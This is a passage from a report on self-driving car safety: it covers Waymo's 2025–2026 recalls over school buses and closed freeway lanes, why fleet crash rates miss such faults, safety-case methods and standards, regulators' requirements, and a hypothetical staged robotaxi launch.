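| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving past a stopped school bus before its lights stopped flashing |
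| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stopping |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed through freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering a closed freeway lane and continuing in it |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responding wrongly to a police officer directing traffic |

The recalls cover thousands of cars because the failures are systematic. The flooding recall, for example, covered both generations of the driving system Waymo was using, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that entering a flooded road can lead to loss of control.

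The recall over traffic direction followed a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped at a junction when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. The officer was then briefly hidden from the car's view, and a collision followed, according to the filing as reported in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

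### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway failures are the clearest case of a fault returning after a fix. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and that five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where people were working. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights.

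Waymo found two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway over staying out of the zone. Better recognition would not have solved the second problem, so the update also changed the priorities and made the cars slow down whenever they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

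The cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

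On 6 November, Waymo changed where its cars could operate so that they would meet fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through lanes closed off with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). That brought the total since the start of October to 11. Waymo said none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The ban will remain until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind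 the wheel.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, although the ban applied only to California. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had now halted the company's freeway rides in the state twice that year. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 4,488 cars, on 19 November. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent fix, and the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

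### School buses

The school-bus fault came from an update. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's software also had a rule to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could now classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on.

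NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's chronology of the fault. The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known failure occurred on 22 September. In October, engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and identified the cause. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to issue a recall. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault but no collisions.

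The rule about holding up buses was in the software before August without causing this behaviour, and it became dangerous only when another part of the software changed how it made predictions. The record of the corrected software began only in November 2025.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the company's update had corrected how they behave around school buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator said most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo reported the update complete. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's public schools had recorded six.

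The query does not establish that the original fault persisted. The later incidents could have other causes, such as the remote assistant's mistake that Koopman described in the Austin case of January 2026, and NHTSA intends to find out. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but not every failure leads to a citation. The first failure in Waymo's chronology did not, and Waymo found it only by monitoring its cars. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

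### Why the crash rate did not reveal these faults

Waymo's crash rate can be accurate and California's ban justified, because they concern different risks. The crash rate averages over all of the fleet's driving, and closed lanes are a very small part of that. In the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, the fleet drove roughly 23 million miles if it kept driving about four million a week. Its cars entered closed lanes eleven times in that period, or about once every two million miles. Even if one of those entries had injured someone, it would have added only one crash to the roughly 15 injury crashes the fleet would normally have over that distance.

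The 11 entries without a collision are weak evidence of how dangerous each one was. Even if every entry carried a 24% chance of a collision, 11 entries would have a 5% chance of producing none. The cars also tended to fail in groups, with five entering construction zones on one day in April and seven on one day in May, probably because several cars running the same software met the same kind of closure. The 11 entries may therefore amount to only a few independent tests.

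If each entry into a closed lane had a one in a hundred chance of seriously injuring or killing a worker, the fleet would cause about one such crash a year at the autumn rate of about 100 entries a year. The fleet currently has about two crashes a year with a serious injury or death, so the total would rise to about three, compared with about 44 for human drivers covering the same distance. Waymo could still report a reduction of more than 90%, even though a fault it already knew about was causing a third of its most serious crashes. The published comparison would not include the extra crash, because it covers only surface streets.

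A failure rate for closed lanes would need a different denominator, the number of closures the cars encountered. Waymo's filing on the construction zones gives the number of entries but not the number of closures its cars handled correctly. Eleven entries would be a rate of about one in 9,000 if the cars met 100,000 closures in the autumn, but about one in 90 if they met 1,000. There is no human benchmark for this either, although people also drive into closed lanes.

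## What evidence should be required before deployment?

A company launching its first driverless cars has no driving record like Waymo's. It cannot show by road testing alone that its cars will rarely kill anyone, and even a long record may not reveal a fault that appears only near closed lanes or school buses. Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Authorities disagree about whether to require a safety case and about what "acceptably safe" should mean.

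### How a safety case works

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim such as "the car is adequately safe" is too vague to check, so it is broken into narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption, and every claim that relies on it is only as sound as the assumption.

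The table shows an invented example for a car that must give way to pedestrians.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car gives way to people on marked crossings at least 999 times in 1,000 |
| Conditions | Daylight, dry roads, speeds up to 30 mph, the current software version |
| Evidence | 3,000 staged encounters on a test track without a failure |
| Argument | That many successes give 95% confidence in the claimed rate, if the staged encounters resemble real ones |
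| Rebutting doubt | A recording shows the car driving past a person in a wheelchair |
| Undercutting doubt | Everyone in the track tests was an adult walking at a steady pace |

Bloomfield and colleagues call such doubts defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim but leaves open whether it is true. The company can respond to either by changing the car, collecting more evidence or narrowing the claim. In this example, it could test the car with wheelchair users, children and people who stop halfway across.

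The wording of a claim also matters. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Jackson (2009) describes an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its software was meant to prevent the pilot from using reverse thrust in the air, but the requirement was to block reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. The wheels didn't turn as the aircraft skimmed over the water, so the software blocked reverse thrust and the aircraft overran the runway. Jackson argues that a requirement about being on the ground might have led someone to question whether turning wheels were a reliable sign of it. Similarly, a claim about how many pedestrians a car detects doesn't establish how many it hits.

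### What the National Research Council asked for

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) applied this approach to software in general. It called for explicit claims, evidence and expertise:

- A claim should state which properties the system will have, what it assumes about its surroundings and how dependable it will be, preferably in numbers.
- The evidence should combine testing with analysis, in a form that outsiders can review for no more than about a tenth of what it cost to prepare.
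- Developers should be free to choose their methods, but they need enough expertise to know when they can safely depart from established practice.

The council also treated people as parts of the system. If a system is safe only when people act in a certain way, the case should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. A robotaxi company would therefore have to provide evidence about its remote assistants as well as its software.

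These demands are hard to meet. Jackson, whose article builds on the council's work, points out that finding bugs makes a reliability claim harder to support. If testing reveals ten bugs, a program needs nearly 20,000 further tests without a failure to support a claim of one failure per 1,000 inputs with 99% confidence. That is about four times as many as it would need if testing had revealed no bugs. He also describes a US government specification that allowed an air-traffic control system only three seconds of downtime a year. Collecting the data to check this would have taken ten years, and officials later relaxed the limit to five minutes. The council accepted that developers who cannot produce the evidence at a reasonable cost may have to simplify a system or not build it.

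### Three standards for different failures

Developers of self-driving cars can draw on three main standards, which cover different kinds of failure.

| Standard | Failures it addresses | What it asks developers to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including software | Rate each hazard, apply development measures to match and limit random hardware failures | A failed chip disables the brakes |
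| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a design that is inadequate even when nothing malfunctions, and from foreseeable misuse | Search for dangerous situations, reduce their risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | A camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky |
| UL 4600 | Any hazard of an autonomous product over its whole life | Write a safety case, obtain an independent assessment and monitor whether the claims hold in service | An update invalidates an earlier test |

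ISO 21448 addresses dangers that can arise without a malfunction. Exponent reported no hardware or software failure in the car involved in the Cruise accident, so a review that looked only for malfunctions could have found nothing wrong. The standard sorts situations by whether they are dangerous and whether developers know about them. Developers then try to reduce the number of dangerous situations, both known and unknown, but they set the acceptable level of remaining risk themselves.

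UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case must consider, including maintenance, updates and people outside the car. Bloomfield and colleagues group it with approaches that set high-level objectives without prescribing how to meet them. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate, so a company can follow it and still choose too weak a target.

### What authorities require in late 2026

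Of the five authorities compared here, only the European Union gives a number for the acceptable failure rate, and that number is indicative.

| Authority | Number | Argument | Audit | Data after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | None | Safety case | Safety management system | Monitoring and incident reports |
| European Union | Indicative death rate | Safety concept and test results | Safety management system | Reports to approval authorities |
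| United Kingdom | None in the Act | Left to detailed regulations | Left to detailed regulations | Government monitoring and annual reports |
| United States, federal | None | Only for exemptions from vehicle standards | None before launch | Crash reports |
| California | None for crashes | Test summary and the company's own certification | None routinely | Crash reports |

The UN forum adopted two parallel texts in June 2026 because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 serves both groups, but each country must write it into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles, was still a draft in November. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so the earliest date is the end of January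 2027.

Both texts rely more on a company's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News adds that companies must show that their simulators are credible. Sidley notes that the draft required cars not to cause collisions but set no measurable threshold. Authorities therefore have to judge each case and are still working out how to do so. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them.

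*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Under it, the EU assesses whether a manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios and whether its test results, especially those from simulation, are valid.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

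The United States does not require federal approval of an autonomous vehicle's driving ability before launch. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes but not whether the software uses the brakes at the right moment. A company whose car lacks standard controls can apply for an exemption. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that the company must generally show that the car is at least as safe as one that meets the standards. Bode's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Zoox received an exemption in summer 2026.

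Federal regulators rely mainly on data collected after launch. NHTSA requires companies to report some crashes within five days and others monthly. In May 2026, crash reports and video led it to investigate how cars from Avride, a company operating in Texas, change lanes and respond to obstacles. But companies still do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

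NHTSA also wants to set tests of "behavioral competencies", the driving skills an automated car should have. Its administrator said manufacturers should be able to know for certain whether a car complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Fixed tests give that certainty and could catch known problems such as driving past school buses, but a car can pass them all and still fail in situations they leave out. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require safety cases instead, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). A House panel approved it in February, but the vehicle-safety bill that the full committee later passed contained no major provisions on automated vehicles, Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June.

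California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. Under rules from 2018, which the state began revising in 2025, a company applying for deployment describes its operational design domain, summarises its tests and certifies that it considers the cars safe. The state's main power is to restrict a permit later. Its Department of Motor Vehicles used this power on 11 November 2026 to ban Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, CBS News reported.

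### Fewer crashes overall, or no unreasonable risk?

The UN rules require a car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk. A car can meet one of these criteria without the other. For example, a robotaxi fleet that reduced serious crashes in a city from 100 a year to 20 could still pose an unreasonable risk if five of those 20 came from a known fault at roadworks.

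People who want to minimize total harm would launch the fleet, because each month of delay would mean about seven more serious crashes. Their opponents reply that road workers would bear a new risk that the company knows about and could remove. The company can satisfy both sides here by keeping its cars away from roadworks, which preserves nearly all of the benefit. But when a company cannot separate the dangerous situation from the rest of its service, regulators have to decide how much extra risk to one group they will accept in exchange for a larger reduction elsewhere.

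Each criterion also has a practical weakness. The effect on total deaths is impossible to measure before launch because doing so would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A ban on unreasonable risk in every situation requires someone to decide what counts as a situation. If analysts divided driving into 1,000 situations and compared a car with human drivers in each, the car would wrongly appear worse in about 50 of them at the usual 5% error rate, even if it was exactly as safe as people in all 1,000.

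Testing the cars in each situation through ordinary driving would also take too long. If a situation makes up 0.1% of driving, collecting 3,000 hours of it takes 3 million hours on the road. Engineers therefore have to look for unreasonable risks mostly through analysis, track tests and simulation. They can do much of that before launch, but they can't compare the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers until the cars have driven enough miles.

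### Do good process and a good argument prove anything?

Critics of current certification object that following good procedures does not show how often a system will fail. The National Research Council agreed that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Jackson gives the example of a radiation-therapy machine in Panama that US regulators had certified, but whose poorly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in 2001. A company could likewise pass an audit of its safety management and still sell cars that crash too often.

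Defenders of audits can reply that process evidence has a narrower purpose, which is to show that the software in the cars is the version engineers tested and that reports of near misses reach someone who can act on them. Without this evidence, a good test result may not apply to the cars on the road. This is a sound reason to require an audit, but the audit is not evidence of a particular MTBF.

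Safety cases have a different weakness. As Leveson has argued, people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. One example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards.

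Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the possible defeaters of a case. They suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false, as one way to find defeaters. Jackson wants a reviewer who is independent of both the developer and the customer, and a case that lists every unjustified assumption. These measures should help if the reviewer has access to the raw data and does not lose work for finding problems. They may help less with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does all the driving. Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that the decisions of such systems are hard to inspect and the causes of their accidents are hard to trace.

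In their 2020 paper, Koopman and Wagner accept that companies will have to launch before they have enough data to be highly confident. They propose that companies compensate with sound engineering, a strong safety culture and strict monitoring of early service. Companies can also limit the harm from a mistaken launch by starting with very few cars.

### An illustrative robotaxi launch

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to run robotaxis in one district of a city, on streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, except in snow or floods. It claims that its cars will have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets, and that it knows of no repeatable fault likely to injure someone. Before launch, it has to support the second claim with hazard analysis, track tests, simulation and an independent counter-case.

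In this hypothetical example, human drivers there have 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.2 that involve a serious or fatal injury. Each robotaxi drives 150 miles a day.

| Stage | Cars | Total driverless miles by the end | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operators on board | 20 | 0 | No unresolved fault that would have injured someone without an operator |
| Small driverless fleet | 20 | 300,000, after 100 days | Fewer than three injury crashes |
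| Larger fleet | 100 | 2.6 million, after 5 more months | No more than two injury crashes in total |
| Full service in the district | 500 | 15 million, after 5½ more months | No crash with a serious or fatal injury |

Testing the small driverless fleet can reliably detect a problem only if the cars are very dangerous. Over 300,000 miles, the fleet would have a 98% chance of at least three injury crashes if its cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, but only a 19% chance if they were twice as dangerous.

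The evidence is much stronger by 2.6 million miles. Cars no safer than human drivers would have a 4% chance of driving that far with at most two injury crashes, while cars five times safer would have an 86% chance. After 15 million miles without a serious or fatal injury, the company could be 95% confident that its rate of such crashes was below the human rate. That distance would not be enough to show the same for deaths alone. At the US death rate in the RAND report, 500 cars would have to drive for about ten years without a death to show it.

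Starting with a small fleet gives investigators time to act. Suppose the cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers, and investigators need two weeks to find out why. In that time, 20 cars would have about one more injury crash, while 500 cars would have about 26. Lawmakers can impose such limits too. A bill in Washington, DC, would have begun with driverless testing and capped the city's fleet at 800 cars, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* reports that the bill failed on a 3–3 committee vote in November 2026, mainly because of concerns about jobs.

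The company also needs warning indicators that change sooner than the crash rate. UL 4600 calls these safety performance indicators, and each one should test a claim in the safety case. For example, the company could claim that its cars wrongly pass a stopped school bus less than once in 1,000 encounters. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Those would take 150 school days to collect if each of its 20 cars meets one stopped bus a day, so the company should stage encounters on a track before launch and count real ones afterwards. It should likewise measure the share of lane closures in which its cars enter the closed lane.

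Following distance and time to collision are useful for more general monitoring. The European Commission tested both on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, following distance would correctly identify the riskier one about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. Both measures can therefore indicate danger, but the company would still need its own data to learn how well they predict its cars' crash rate.

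New software should go to a few cars first. Twenty cars cover 42,000 miles in two weeks, and human drivers would have about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. Crashes are too rare to reveal a bad update in that time, so the company would have to rely on the indicators and on replaying recorded situations.

Finally, the company sets conditions for withdrawal before launch:

- If cars enter a closed lane or pass a stopped school bus, it keeps them away from such places until it has fixed the fault and tested the fix.
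- If the fleet reaches three injury crashes within the first 300,000 miles, or engineers cannot explain a serious crash, it stops driverless service.
- If a dangerous fault returns after the company has reported it fixed, an independent reviewer must approve the next fix before service resumes.

Stopping the service must also be safe, because hundreds of cars that halt where they are can block ambulances. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The company should also give the regulator its limits in advance, because once 500 cars are earning fares, it will have a strong incentive to explain away a breach.
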